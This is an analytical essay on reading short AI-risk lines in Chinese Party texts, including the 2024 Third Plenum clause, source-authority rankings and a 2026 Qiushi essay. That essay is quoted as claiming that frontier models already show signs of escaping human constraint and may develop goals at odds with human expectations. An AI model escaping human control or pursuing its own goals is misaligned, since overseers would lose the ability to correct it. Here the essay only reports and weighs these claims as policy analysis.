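# How to read a single line on AI risk in a Chinese Communist Party document

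## The documents, the lines and the question they raise

The Chinese Communist Party governs China in part through published documents, from multi-year reform plans to summaries of its leaders' meetings. Since at least 2018, some of these documents have mentioned risks from artificial intelligence, usually in a sentence or less. In July 2024 the Party's leaders adopted a 50-page plan that included an instruction to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度), referred to here as "the 2024 clause".

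Foreign analysts have inferred a good deal from lines this short. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, many observers took the 2024 clause as a hint that Beijing would create its own version of the British and American institutes for testing advanced AI models. Similar arguments followed the summary of a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025 and a November 2026 essay in a Party journal on AI and human survival.

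### The bodies and the publications

The Central Committee is a body of a few hundred senior officials that acts for the whole Party between its congresses, which meet every five years. The Politburo, the Committee's top two dozen or so members, runs the Party between Committee meetings under the General Secretary, Xi Jinping. A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee, and a Decision is the long policy document that a plenum adopts (some official translations call it a Resolution). Third plenums are known for economic reform because the one in 1978 began the "Reform and Opening Up" of the Chinese economy. The 2024 Decision also came from a Third Plenum, and Xi added a 21-page explanation. According to *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a digest by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the Decision contains 300 reform measures to be completed by 2029.

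A Politburo study session is a smaller meeting where members hear a prepared lecture on a chosen subject and the General Secretary gives closing remarks. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a 2025 collection of expert comments from a Stanford project, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society described these sessions as a chance for specialists to inform the leaders and for Xi to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. Outsiders get only a readout, the official summary that the state news agency Xinhua publishes, and without a transcript they cannot tell what its editors left out.

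*People's Daily* and *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") come up often. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Central Committee, and Wu Guoguang, who edited its commentary in the 1980s, called it a "vehicle of command". *Qiushi* is the Party's theory journal, where officials explain policy at greater length.

### Why outsiders read the published text so closely

Outsiders do not see the arguments that come before a Decision. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Howard Wang (2025) describes an internal channel, where officials and their advisers argue in papers with limited circulation, and a public one, where the propaganda system publishes the position once the leaders have settled on it. The published version shows little trace of the argument.

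Drafting is slow. The leadership picks a team and gives it directions, the team researches and writes, officials across the system comment, and a top body (usually the Politburo) approves the text. A Party Congress report attracts several thousand suggested revisions over about a year. According to Party media, the Decision of the 2013 plenum took 200 days and went back to Xi repeatedly, though Wang warns that such accounts tend to flatter Xi.

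Other sources of information on this process have become scarcer. Jonah Victor, who had worked as a China analyst at the US Department of Defense, collects the evidence in *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024). *The New York Times* had twelve correspondents in China in 2008 and two by 2024. In 2023 foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to the main Chinese archive of academic journals. The Berlin think tank MERICS found that ministries published 88 percent of their top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68 percent in 2022. But Victor argues that because the regime controls its media so tightly and allows only what suits it, a change in what the media print can indicate a change in policy.

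The documents are also written mainly for Party officials, not foreigners. Lower-level Party committees must hold regular study sessions on what the centre has decided, and officials show their support by repeating the leaders' wording, a practice called *biaotai* (表态, "declaring one's position"). One local official told the sociologist Xueguang Zhou that a report to superiors which fails to mention the projects they have dictated "is not a good report", however much work it describes. For such an official, a line in a Decision is close to a work order, which is a reason to take it seriously. But the pressure to repeat the leaders' wording makes repetition harder to interpret. If twenty ministries repeat a phrase about AI risk, they may only be passing on one signal from above, and Party leaders complain about officials who repeat the words and then do nothing.

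### Tifa

A *tifa* (提法) is a fixed official wording for a subject. The Party uses such wordings "deliberately, never profligately", according to Qian Gang in *Watchwords the Life of the Party* (2012), published by China Media Project, a research group that studies official Chinese language. Officials must repeat a tifa word for word, because under Party doctrine a change in wording means a change in judgment.

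Wang's main example concerns the order of China's priorities. In 2002 General Secretary Jiang Zemin declared that development must be the Party's "top priority", and every later Party Congress report carried some version of the phrase. In 2014 Xi began trying out wordings that put security on a level with development, but the plenum of 2015 and the five-year plan that followed still put development first, and Party media seldom repeated his phrases. The leadership did not collectively adopt the "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全) until 2020, in a plenum and then in the next five-year plan. Searching a database of Chinese newspapers, Wang found the phrase 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021. National security had become an aim of economic planning alongside growth, although Xi's 2022 Congress report also kept the old phrase about development.

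Wang concludes that an analyst in 2014 could not have known whether Xi's new phrases described a policy or a proposal that his colleagues were resisting. The six-year gap became visible only when it ended. A new phrase about AI risk may be just as hard to interpret for years after it first appears.

Wang also distinguishes two kinds of counting that foreign readers often confuse. When a phrase spreads across many newspapers, it shows that officials are taking it up, but the number of times a word occurs in one document shows very little. The word for "security" occurs 91 times in the 2022 Congress report, up from 54 in the 2017 one, and Wang thinks the analysts who inferred a shift in priorities from that rise used a bad method.

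The habit of thinking in tifa extends to diplomacy. In September 2026 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the American use of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" after a summit between Xi and President Trump. In Qiushi's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) ("Foreign Ministry spokesperson answers a question on AI"), the spokesperson said that China respected the American side's tifa, but kept using the term "artificial intelligence".

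### Anquan, and four things it may refer to

The Chinese word for "security", *anquan* (安全), also means "safety". English uses "safety" for the worry that a machine will do harm and "security" for the worry that an enemy will attack it. In Chinese, readers have to infer the meaning from context, which often leaves it unclear. Since 2018 China's leaders have asked for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控). DigiChina translated *anquan* in this phrase as "secure" in 2018, while contributors to its 2025 forum translated it as "safe". Matt Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, uses "safety/security" where the context is ambiguous.

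A line about AI *anquan* may refer to any of four things.

**Loss of control of frontier AI.** This is the risk that the most capable general-purpose systems come to act outside human direction. Western specialists often mean this by "AI safety", and some prominent Chinese scientists share the concern. Wen Gao, a laboratory director who has led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper on systems that repeatedly improve themselves until they far surpass human thinking. He and his co-authors argued that the default result would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. In the same year, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology called in its ethical norms for keeping AI "always under human control".

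**Large-scale accidents and misuse** could cause a disaster even if people remain in charge of the system. For example, something the public depends on could fail, or a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A government that fears this will use the same measures it uses against epidemics and industrial accidents, such as monitoring and emergency response.

**Cybersecurity and content control.** China's first rules aimed specifically at AI, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. Sheehan explains that these were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals are central to its plans for AI, and that parts of the official idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the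 standards of freer societies".

A leader may be concerned with the security of Party rule or of domestic supply, and so want AI that does not weaken the Party, or chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. The word "controllable" easily misleads English readers. In the phrase "independent and controllable" (自主可控), which officials apply to chips and basic software, it refers to avoiding foreign dependence, not to keeping a machine from escaping its makers. Sheehan thinks that even the older formula of "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI was mainly about national security and sovereign control.

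One text can cover several of these. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document of September 2025, covers information content, effects on the labour market and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers it a significant evolution in the risks covered, and notes that the Party's focus on content has not weakened. So a reader who sees *anquan* in a title learns almost nothing about which danger the drafters had in mind.

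### The dispute

Some analysts treat a new line on AI risk as real evidence of what worries the leadership. They reason that space in a top document is limited, many offices want some of it, and the text passes through many hands before the Politburo sees it. A line that survives had a sponsor, and no one powerful enough to remove it chose to. Sheehan, whom Bit Wise quotes, called the 2024 clause "the clearest indication we've seen" that concern about AI safety had reached the top of the Party. China Media Project likewise judged in *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) that the subject had moved rapidly up the agenda. The consultancy Concordia AI reasoned similarly about the 2026 five-year plan in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. It found general mechanisms and few specific risks, but thought the amount of safety content notable in a plan for the whole economy and society.

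Sceptics answer that long documents mention everything. The 2024 Decision contains 300 measures, so it has room for AI safety, and it mentions AI in three other places, including a list of industries to promote. Bit Wise calls the document "aspirational", and commentators complained at the time that it had few specifics. The drafting process can also support the sceptics' case, because if thousands of suggestions come in, a ministry may get its favourite subject mentioned with little burden on anyone, provided the line sets no budget or deadline. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was likewise struck by the April 2025 readout's continuity with earlier messages, while other contributors to the DigiChina forum saw a new level of concern.

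The sceptics can also point to a bad precedent. In February 2024 several news organisations reported that Beijing had hardened its line on Taiwan, partly because the senior leader Wang Huning had promised to "resolutely combat" Taiwanese independence. The previous year's word had been "oppose". But China Media Project's *Talking at Cross Straits* (2024) found that the official who presided over the same meeting in 2022 had urged "crushing" it, so the new wording could equally be read as a softening. In March the premier's annual report left out the phrase "peaceful reunification", and Reuters put the omission in a headline. Within days *People's Daily* carried a front-page message from Xi that used the phrase.

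The Taiwan episode is strong evidence that comparing one speech with last year's is not enough. It is weaker evidence that the words mean nothing, because the China Media Project settled the matter by consulting a more authoritative text, and the change from "development first" was real. Both camps accept that the Party chooses its words with care, but they disagree about how much people give up by putting a line in. Even a line that required a sacrifice would only show that the leadership was paying attention to *anquan*, and it could have had chips in mind.

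### What turns on the answer

Much of the American debate about slowing AI development depends on a guess about whether China would slow down too. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. The claim that China won't is partly about what its leaders believe, and Party texts are among the few public sources on that.

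The events of 2026 have not settled the question. On consecutive days in September, The Straits Times published two different accounts. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried American researchers. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing's more immediate fear was of people using AI to tear society apart. That month China's Foreign Ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". At the summit that followed, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but Channing Lee (2026) observes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither agreed to slow anything down. In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails",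 according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a survey of Chinese reactions by the blogger jacquesthibs; the Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang found scepticism about a slowdown in Chinese technology and policy circles, but not outright rejection.

Foreign governments chiefly want to know whether Beijing would bargain over extreme AI risk, or act on it. It could do either without the other. A leadership that feared losing control of AI might regulate its own companies but sign no agreement because it distrusted Washington. A leadership that was not much afraid might still sign one. Sheehan notes that China had another motive for joining the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in 2023, which was to avoid being shut out of international rule-making. Sheehan's precedent for a bargain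 is the Cold War, when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. Any such engagement on AI would first require both governments to recognise a common threat.

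## Ranking the source: who speaks in a Party text

In the second week of September 2026, Chinese state media carried two different accounts of the danger from AI. On 10 September Guangming Online, the website of a national newspaper, posted a "doomsday warning" that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity. That Sunday the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks. In a Bloomberg column, Catherine Thorbecke pointed out that Chen never mentioned human extinction. His main concerns were deepfakes, influence operations and cognitive warfare, followed by cyber attacks.

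The Guangming item contains no Chinese official's opinion, though it sounds more alarming than Chen's essay. A translation in David Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* shows that Guangming had copied a story from the tabloid *Global Times*, which had summarised the American outlet Axios, which had reported the fears of three researchers at the American AI company Anthropic. Chen's essay is much better evidence of what a Chinese official body thinks because it came from the head of a ministry, even though that ministry deals with influence operations and not with extinction.

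### The scales that Godwin and Miller use

The usual way of ranking Chinese texts comes from analysts, including Alice Miller, who read the Chinese press for the US government during the Cold War. Analysts in this tradition call a text authoritative if it expresses the collective view of the Party leadership. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, Godwin and Miller (2013) applied the method to the warnings Beijing gave before it used or threatened force. They use separate scales for leaders, official protests and the press.

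Leaders rank by office. The General Secretary comes first, then other Politburo members, then ministers and the heads of Central Committee departments, then provincial chiefs. Among official protests, a statement in the name of the government outranks one in the name of the Foreign Ministry, and a spokesperson's answer at a press briefing ranks lowest.

The rule is stricter for the press. On foreign disputes, Godwin and Miller accept only *People's Daily* as authoritative, and only articles that represent the paper as an institution, namely the editorial (社论) and, one step down, the "commentator article" (本报评论员文章). The "editorial department article" ranks above both but is rare, and was kept for events like Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin in 1956. News reports, signed articles and minor commentaries do not count, even in the same issue. Nor does commentary from Xinhua, unless the agency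 marks it as "authorised".

Articles bylined "observer" or "special commentator" clearly matter more than ordinary comment but do not plainly represent the paper's view, and analysts call them quasi-authoritative. The use of such labels changes over time, so a ranking learned in one decade can mislead in the next. During the border dispute with India in the early 1960s, for example, *People's Daily* used "observer" articles where it would later have used commentator articles.

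The border crisis with Vietnam illustrates the scales. In late July 1978 only local officials protested. A vice foreign minister took up the complaint in August, *People's Daily* made its first authoritative comment on 4 September, and by late October the Foreign Ministry was issuing "strong protests" in its own name. The paper moved up to an editorial on 10 November and ran another, headed "Our Forbearance Is Limited", on 25 December. Chinese troops attacked on 17 February 1979, the day Beijing issued a government statement. In 1991, by contrast, when Taiwan's main opposition party adopted a platform of independence, the paper never went above commentator articles on Taiwan's politics, and Beijing did not raise the prospect of military intervention.

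In the Vietnam case, the wording got harsher as the rank of the speaker rose. Beijing did not announce a decision through one strong sentence from a junior source with no statement from anyone more senior. This is the study's most useful finding for someone reading about AI, but it needs to be applied with care. Beijing wanted Hanoi to understand those warnings, whereas the drafters of a reform plan have no foreign reader in mind. Godwin and Miller also reconstructed each sequence years later, knowing how it ended.

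### An order for texts on AI

Adapted to domestic policy, the ranking looks roughly like this, with the most authoritative texts first.

| Text | Who drafts it | Who approves it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Committee Decision | A drafting group led by the General Secretary | The Politburo, then the plenum | All Party bodies, and the government through them |
| Politburo readout | Central Party staff, with Xinhua as publisher | The central leadership | Officials study it and look for tasks in it |
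| General Secretary's speech | Staff and the departments concerned | The General Secretary | As with a readout, and more firmly if a plenum later adopts the wording |
| *People's Daily* editorial or commentator article | The paper's senior commentary staff | The paper's leaders, and higher offices on grave subjects | Nobody directly, but officials treat it as the current line |
| Commentary under a pen name | Staff writers or an outside office | The outlet's editors, sometimes a higher office | Nobody |
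| Signed article by an official | The official and staff | The official and the outlet's editors | In practice, the official's subordinates |
| Ministry paper | The ministry, often with outside experts | The ministry, or the cabinet for larger measures | Whoever the rules name, or nobody if it is only guidance |
| Expert remark | The expert | The editors who print it | Nobody |

The Party publishes little about how these texts are drafted and approved, except for the Decision. The entries for readouts and commentaries describe normal practice, so an outsider who applies them to a particular text is partly guessing. The order in the middle of the table is also rough, because the rank of a signed article depends on who wrote it. One by a Politburo member would outrank most pen-name commentaries, while one by a professor belongs at the bottom with the expert remarks.

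The Decision ranks above the General Secretary's own speeches because it shows that the rest of the leadership has agreed to a position, not just that the most powerful person wants it. On foreign policy, Godwin and Miller treat any leader's statement as the consensus of the leadership, because all leaders are expected to convey the same position. That assumption can fail in domestic policy. For example, it took six years for a plenum to adopt Xi's 2014 wordings on security.

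Where a leader's words are published also matters. Officials vet them before Chinese media publish them, and Godwin and Miller advise caution with words that reach the public only through foreign media. After Xi and Trump met in November 2026, jacquesthibs reports, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Bessent's remark is an American account of Xi's position, so it doesn't belong in a ranking of Chinese texts.

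The table ranks texts by how well they represent the leadership's view. Ministry papers sit low because a ministry speaks for a small part of the system. They may still have more practical effect than anything above them, since a regulation on deepfakes, unlike a *People's Daily* editorial, can lead to a fine. A reader who wants to know what companies must do should start near the bottom.

Labels can also mislead. On 9 January 2026 *People's Daily* printed a dialogue on why the world was paying attention to "super AI". It identified one speaker, Peng Fei, as 本报评论员, "this paper's commentator". The same characters mark an authoritative commentator article, but here they give Peng's job. The other speaker was Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Anything Zeng said there about superintelligence belongs on the expert rung. The decision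 to print the dialogue is also a small piece of evidence, since the editors evidently thought the subject fit for the Party's main newspaper.

### How a clause gets into a Decision

The 2024 clause appears in one of the highest-ranking Party texts. In *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, Xi says the Politburo decided in November 2023 to set up a group to draft the resolution that contains the clause. The group worked under the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of leaders at the top of the Party. Xi led the drafting, and three other Standing Committee members, Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, were his deputies.

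On 27 November the Central Committee asked localities, departments and some individuals for their views on the agenda. They sent back suggestions about the theme, the framework and the major reforms to include. The group held its first meeting on 8 December. On 7 May 2024 a draft went out to selected Party members, including retired senior officials. It also went to the minor political parties that the Communist Party permits, and to some companies, scholars and experts. The group received 1,911 comments and made 221 revisions. The Standing Committee reviewed drafts three times and the Politburo twice before the plenum met in July.

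A member of the drafting group could therefore write a clause into the first version, a ministry could propose it during the winter, or someone could add it in response to the May draft. The last route looks narrow, because there was about one revision for every nine comments. A single revision may have answered several comments, but many comments must have led to nothing. This counts somewhat against the sceptics' view that any ministry can slip its favourite subject into the document. The comparison is loose, because Xi does not break down the 221 revisions, and many may have changed only a word.

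Xi also does not say which route the AI clause took. If it was already in the May draft, ministries that disliked it had a chance to object and either did not or were overruled. If it was added later, the drafting group chose it over hundreds of other suggestions. Either way, the Politburo approved it as part of the entire document, and outsiders do not know how much time, if any, its members spent on AI.

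Xi's speech presenting the draft to the plenum gives the clause slightly more weight than its neighbours. Xi picked out some of the measures as highlights, and under national security listed "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in a sentence with four other items, including emergency response and population management. The speech could not have mentioned most of the Decision's 300 measures, so whoever prepared it thought this one worth the leaders' attention. In a passage on why China faces rising risks, Xi mentioned regional conflicts, foreign attempts to contain China and unforeseen "black swan" events, but not AI.

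Once a clause is in a Central Committee document, ministries can cite the Committee when they ask for staff, money or a new law. A commentary doesn't give them that authority, however alarming its language.

### Pen names and Qing Yuan

Chinese Party media often publish under invented names. *People's Daily* runs long political essays by "Ren Zhongping" (任仲平), a pun on the Chinese for "important *People's Daily* commentary", and foreign-policy comment by "Zhong Sheng" (钟声), "sound of the bell", which can also be heard as "voice of China". A pen name lets a team or an office take a position without committing any named official to it. A text signed this way carries more weight than one signed by a professor and less than an editorial. Its exact weight depends on who is behind the name, which readers usually cannot find out.

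The best recent example for AI is an essay in *Qiushi*, issue 22 of 2026, whose title translates as "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance". The journal posted it online on 16 November. The byline is Qing Yuan (青原), with no post, institution or biographical note. When *Qiushi*'s sister publication runs a piece by an outside scholar, it gives the scholar's university and title, so Qing Yuan is probably a pen name. We can't tell from the byline whether the writer is one editor, a team at the journal or an office elsewhere in the Party or government.

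The essay is not authoritative by Godwin and Miller's strict test, because it did not appear in *People's Daily* as the paper's own comment. That test may be too strict for a domestic reader. *Qiushi* is a Central Committee journal, and its editors would be unlikely to print something under a house name if they knew the leadership rejected it. "Quasi-authoritative" is a reasonable label, though it rests on a guess about the byline.

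### The sentence about human survival

Qing Yuan describes four challenges for global governance. AI changes faster than regulators can follow, its risks cross borders, poorer countries are falling behind, and countries disagree about ethics. The sentence that caught foreign attention is in the paragraph on cross-border risks. That paragraph covers deepfakes of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and electricity systems, autonomous weapons, and the danger that an algorithm's mistake will escalate a conflict, before turning to something Qing Yuan calls "even more alarming".

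In this sentence, Qing Yuan states as a present fact that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan then writes that, in the course of an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI may develop goals that do not match human expectations, and that major risks that threaten human survival might even appear. Qing Yuan hedges the claim about survival most heavily.

The meaning of 智能爆发 is open to dispute. In English, an "intelligence explosion" is a process in which AI systems improve themselves so quickly that they far surpass human abilities. The more usual Chinese term for this is 智能爆炸, and jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take Qing Yuan's wording as a looser "intelligence burst", which could mean little more than rapid progress. The rest of the sentence favours the technical meaning, because it connects the process to AI developing its own goals. The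 sentence refers to human survival on either reading.

The survival risk is the last and worst item in an argument for international cooperation. Qing Yuan goes on to say that all these risks spread quickly and ignore borders, so no country can handle them alone. The essay's second part complains that global rules are slow, scattered and weakly enforced, and blames "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. A writer making that case has a reason to mention the most frightening danger that all countries share, whether or not anyone in Beijing worries about it. But the deepfakes and the attacks on power grids would have supported the case well enough, so Qing Yuan didn't need to bring up human survival.

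### The remedies

The essay's third part contains four proposals. The first is to develop and share tools for detecting deepfakes, tracing software flaws and assessing risks. The second is a flexible system of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with red lines and AI "always under human control". The third is help for developing countries and continued dialogue on issues such as autonomous weapons. The fourth is to begin cooperation in fields of low political sensitivity, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust before trying anything harder.

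Qing Yuan proposes nothing that would slow AI development, such as a pause, a limit on computing power or a licence for training the most capable models, and wants governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Only the red lines and human control directly address the survival sentence, and the essay does not specify where the lines should be or who would enforce them. Qing Yuan starts with weather warnings and explains the choice by pointing to distrust between governments. This makes sense if distrust is the main obstacle, but it would be a strange place to start if the writer believed that frontier models were already slipping out of control.

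On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website reused most of the essay in two shorter pieces, posted within a minute of each other. One has the part on risks, including the survival sentence, and the other has the remedies. Neither includes the middle part, with its complaint about export controls. Both carry the byline of a web column, 是说新语, and credit Qing Yuan at the end. A reader who finds only one of the pieces will therefore miss either the remedies or the warning about extinction.

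The reprint carries some weight because the editors ran the sentence again unchanged eleven days after it was first published, when foreigners had already begun to discuss it. But it came from the same publisher. The wording would carry more weight if *People's Daily* used it in a commentator article or a ministry put it in a plan.

### Two readings of the essay

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same survey says some readers may reply that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and that it does not call for slowing down.

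These positions can both be right, because Sheehan's claim is about the outlet and the reply is about the text. *Qiushi* is very authoritative and also publishes Xi's speeches, but a pen-name essay is far from the most authoritative thing it prints.

The phrase "the journal's own view" could mislead a Western reader, though. *Qiushi*'s editors answer to the Central Committee and have no independent editorial line, and Qing Yuan presents the essay as an elaboration of a speech Xi gave in July 2026. The essay most likely means that Party writers are now allowed to say in a leading journal that AI might threaten human survival. That is a real change if, as Sheehan believes, no earlier text of this rank had gone so far. It is still much less than a decision by the leadership that the threat is serious enough to act on, and the essay doesn't commit any official to do anything.

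### A tool without a mind

Five months earlier, *Qiushi*'s sister journal, *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), had published an essay with a very different tone. The essay, the first of three by invited scholars, appeared in issue 11 of 2026 and was posted online on 11 June. Yang Jianlei, a professor of computer science at Beihang University in Beijing, argued that AI is neither a mysterious "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box. He wrote that people really want to develop a technical system that extends human abilities, not another "mind" separate from them. He called fears of machines replacing people a fog that could lead to strategic misjudgement. Drawing on Marxist theory, he classed AI as a new tool of production, with no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own.

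The two essays would lead an official to worry about different things, though they do not strictly contradict each other. A system without consciousness could still pursue the wrong goal, and Yang wanted monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, much as Qing Yuan did later. But Yang saw the pressing dangers as dependence on foreign chips and wasted investment in oversized models. His account has no obvious place for the idea that a model might escape its makers' control.

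Yang's essay also ranks lower. It is signed with a real name and a university post, and the editors introduced the three contributions as material "for readers' reference", a phrase that avoids endorsing them. The essay therefore doesn't prove that the Party regards AI as a harmless tool. It is better evidence that in June 2026 Party writers had no fixed tifa they had to follow on the subject, since a scholar could dismiss talk of machine minds in one of the Party's theory journals. It is harder to tell whether that was still true after November. If signed essays in the same journals keep describing AI as only a tool, Qing Yuan's sentence was probably one permitted opinion among several. If they begin to repeat the warning about human survival, that warning may be turning into a formula.

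### Questions for placing a new text

A reader can do most of the ranking before translating any line closely. These questions cover it, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to answer.

1. **Whose claim is it?** If a Chinese outlet is reporting what foreign scientists or companies fear, the text has no rank at all as a statement of Chinese views.
2. **Did a collective body adopt the text?** A plenum or the Politburo puts it at the top. A speech by Xi comes just below, in the version that Chinese media published.
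3. **What exactly is the label?** In *People's Daily*, an editorial or commentator article speaks for the paper. A dialogue, a column or a signed article does not.
4. **If there is a name, is there a post after it?** A minister's post gives the text a ministry's weight, and a professor's gives it very little. No post at all suggests a pen name, and the reader should look for other essays under the same byline to see what subjects it covers.
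5. **Does the text tell anyone to do anything?** A named ministry or a deadline matters more than a vivid description of the danger.
6. **Has a separate or higher source repeated the claim?** RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) offers a six-question guide to telling real Chinese military threats from noise, and tests it on Hu Xijin, then editor of *Global Times*, who had threatened Australia. Other government and media outlets did not take up the threats, and RAND judged them extremely unlikely to be an authoritative signal.
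7. **What do higher-ranking texts on the same subject leave out?** Chen Yixin's essay appeared two months before Qing Yuan's, under the name of a serving minister, and did not mention extinction. Anyone who quotes the *Qiushi* sentence as Beijing's view has to explain why the minister left it out, or show that something changed between September and November.

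## Reading the 2024 Third Plenum clause in full

The 2024 clause is the second half of a sentence that opens with a call to strengthen the cybersecurity system (加强网络安全体制建设). The clause reads 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which the official translators rendered as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Bit Wise prints the Chinese beside the official English.

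In Chinese the clause is twelve characters long. It has no subject, so it doesn't specify which ministry should do the work, and it doesn't define the danger. Its only deadline is 2029, which applies to all of the Decision's 300 measures. *AI Safety in China #20* later counted it among the vaguer high-level statements on AI safety, although its publisher, the consultancy Concordia AI, usually takes such lines seriously. An analyst therefore has to work out the clause's meaning from the drafters' choice of words, the surrounding lines and what Party writers published afterwards.

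### Translating twelve characters

The official English text, the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), comes from a Party body, the Institute of Party History and Literature. *Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and the translators switched between the two around the clause. They wrote food and drug "safety", then "biosafety and biosecurity" for a single Chinese term (生物安全), then "cybersecurity", then the "safety" of AI. In the heading above these lines, they translated 公共安全 as "public security". An English reader could mistake that for police work, since China's police ministry is the Ministry of Public Security, and "public safety" would be closer.

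The choice between "safety" and "security" affects whether a foreign reader pictures dangerous models or hackers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, draws attention to "safety" because translators had used "security" in some earlier documents. Perhaps someone in the Party wanted foreigners to see the clause as part of the international discussion, or perhaps the translators were just using the usual English term, which had been in the news since Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Either way, only the English changed, and the officials who must carry out the clause work from the Chinese.

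Some Chinese scholars translated the clause differently. Zhang and Li (2025) used it word for word in their paper's Chinese title and chose "security" for the English one, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*. Both work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, so unfamiliarity with the official vocabulary doesn't explain their choice.

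监管 combines a character for watching with one for managing. The official translation, "oversight", sounds light in English, like a committee that receives reports. Sheehan's "supervision and regulation" sounds heavier, because a regulator can issue binding rules and punish those who break them. The Decision's own translators were inconsistent. In a line on internet platforms, which had recently come through a crackdown, they translated the same four characters, 监管制度, as a "system for its routine regulation". CSIS, a Washington think tank, translated them as "regulatory institutions" in its excerpts from a Party handbook, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. The Chinese wording is therefore no reason to expect lighter regulation for AI than for internet platforms. Nor is it a reason to expect heavy regulation, since officials use 监管 for anything from licensing to occasional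 inspections.

制度 means a set of rules and procedures, while the Chinese word for an organisation is 机构. The wording therefore gives little support to observers who expected a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, although rules may need an organisation to enforce them. Sheehan thought a new institute would be a strong signal of official concern, and reported rumours throughout 2024 that well-placed people were lobbying for one. He also noted that the government had not announced one and that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI.

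The verb may be the most informative word in the clause. For AI safety, the drafters chose 建立, "establish", which implies that no oversight system existed yet. Elsewhere in the Decision, they used 完善, "improve", for the mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI, on which the internet regulator had already issued rules in 2023. That clause also pairs management with development, which the safety clause does not. But 建立 is a common verb in the Decision, also used for a system of corporate research reserves and for technology insurance. It shows that the drafters regarded AI safety oversight as new, but not that they thought it urgent.

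### The lines around the clause

The clause is in the Decision's national security section, under public security governance. That subsection covers emergency response and disaster relief, food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity, with AI directly after cybersecurity. A separate clause on generative AI is in the section on cyberspace and public opinion.

Based on this arrangement, Sheehan thinks the clause concerns large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial disasters or epidemics. He also says "with confidence" that it does not concern the Party's worries about what generative AI might write, because the Decision deals with those elsewhere.

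The text offers good support for his view that the clause does not refer to content control. China's most developed AI rules concern what chatbots and deepfakes may show, and the drafters covered those rules in a separate clause. They put that clause beside online opinion, used the milder word 管理 ("management") and asked only for improvements. Because the two clauses use different verbs and appear in different parts of the document, they probably refer to different tasks.

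The link with cybersecurity complicates this. Sheehan mentions it only briefly, calling the cybersecurity provision vague, but it deserves more attention. The drafters joined the two subjects in one sentence and may have had the same office in mind for both, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also the main regulator of online content. According to China Media Project, a cybersecurity standards committee under the Administration published a standard in 2023 for "clean" training data, meaning data without sensitive political content. The Administration thus handles both cybersecurity and censorship, and if it were given the job of building the new system, content control could become part of that system whatever the drafters intended. However, the drafters had separated cybersecurity from online opinion, which suggests that in this document they used the term to mean attacks and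 breakdowns. The link therefore does little to weaken Sheehan's reading of the text, but it makes it harder to predict which risks the eventual rules would cover.

It also bears on his claim about scale. A hacked model or a leak of training data is a cybersecurity problem, and most cybersecurity problems are not disasters. The other subjects listed with AI are not all large-scale either. Food and drug regulators spend much of their time on ordinary products, one factory or one bad batch at a time. The subjects in this subsection share a way of working, in which officials inspect, monitor, give early warning and respond to emergencies. AI's inclusion among them is better evidence of how the state meant to handle AI than of how big a catastrophe it feared.

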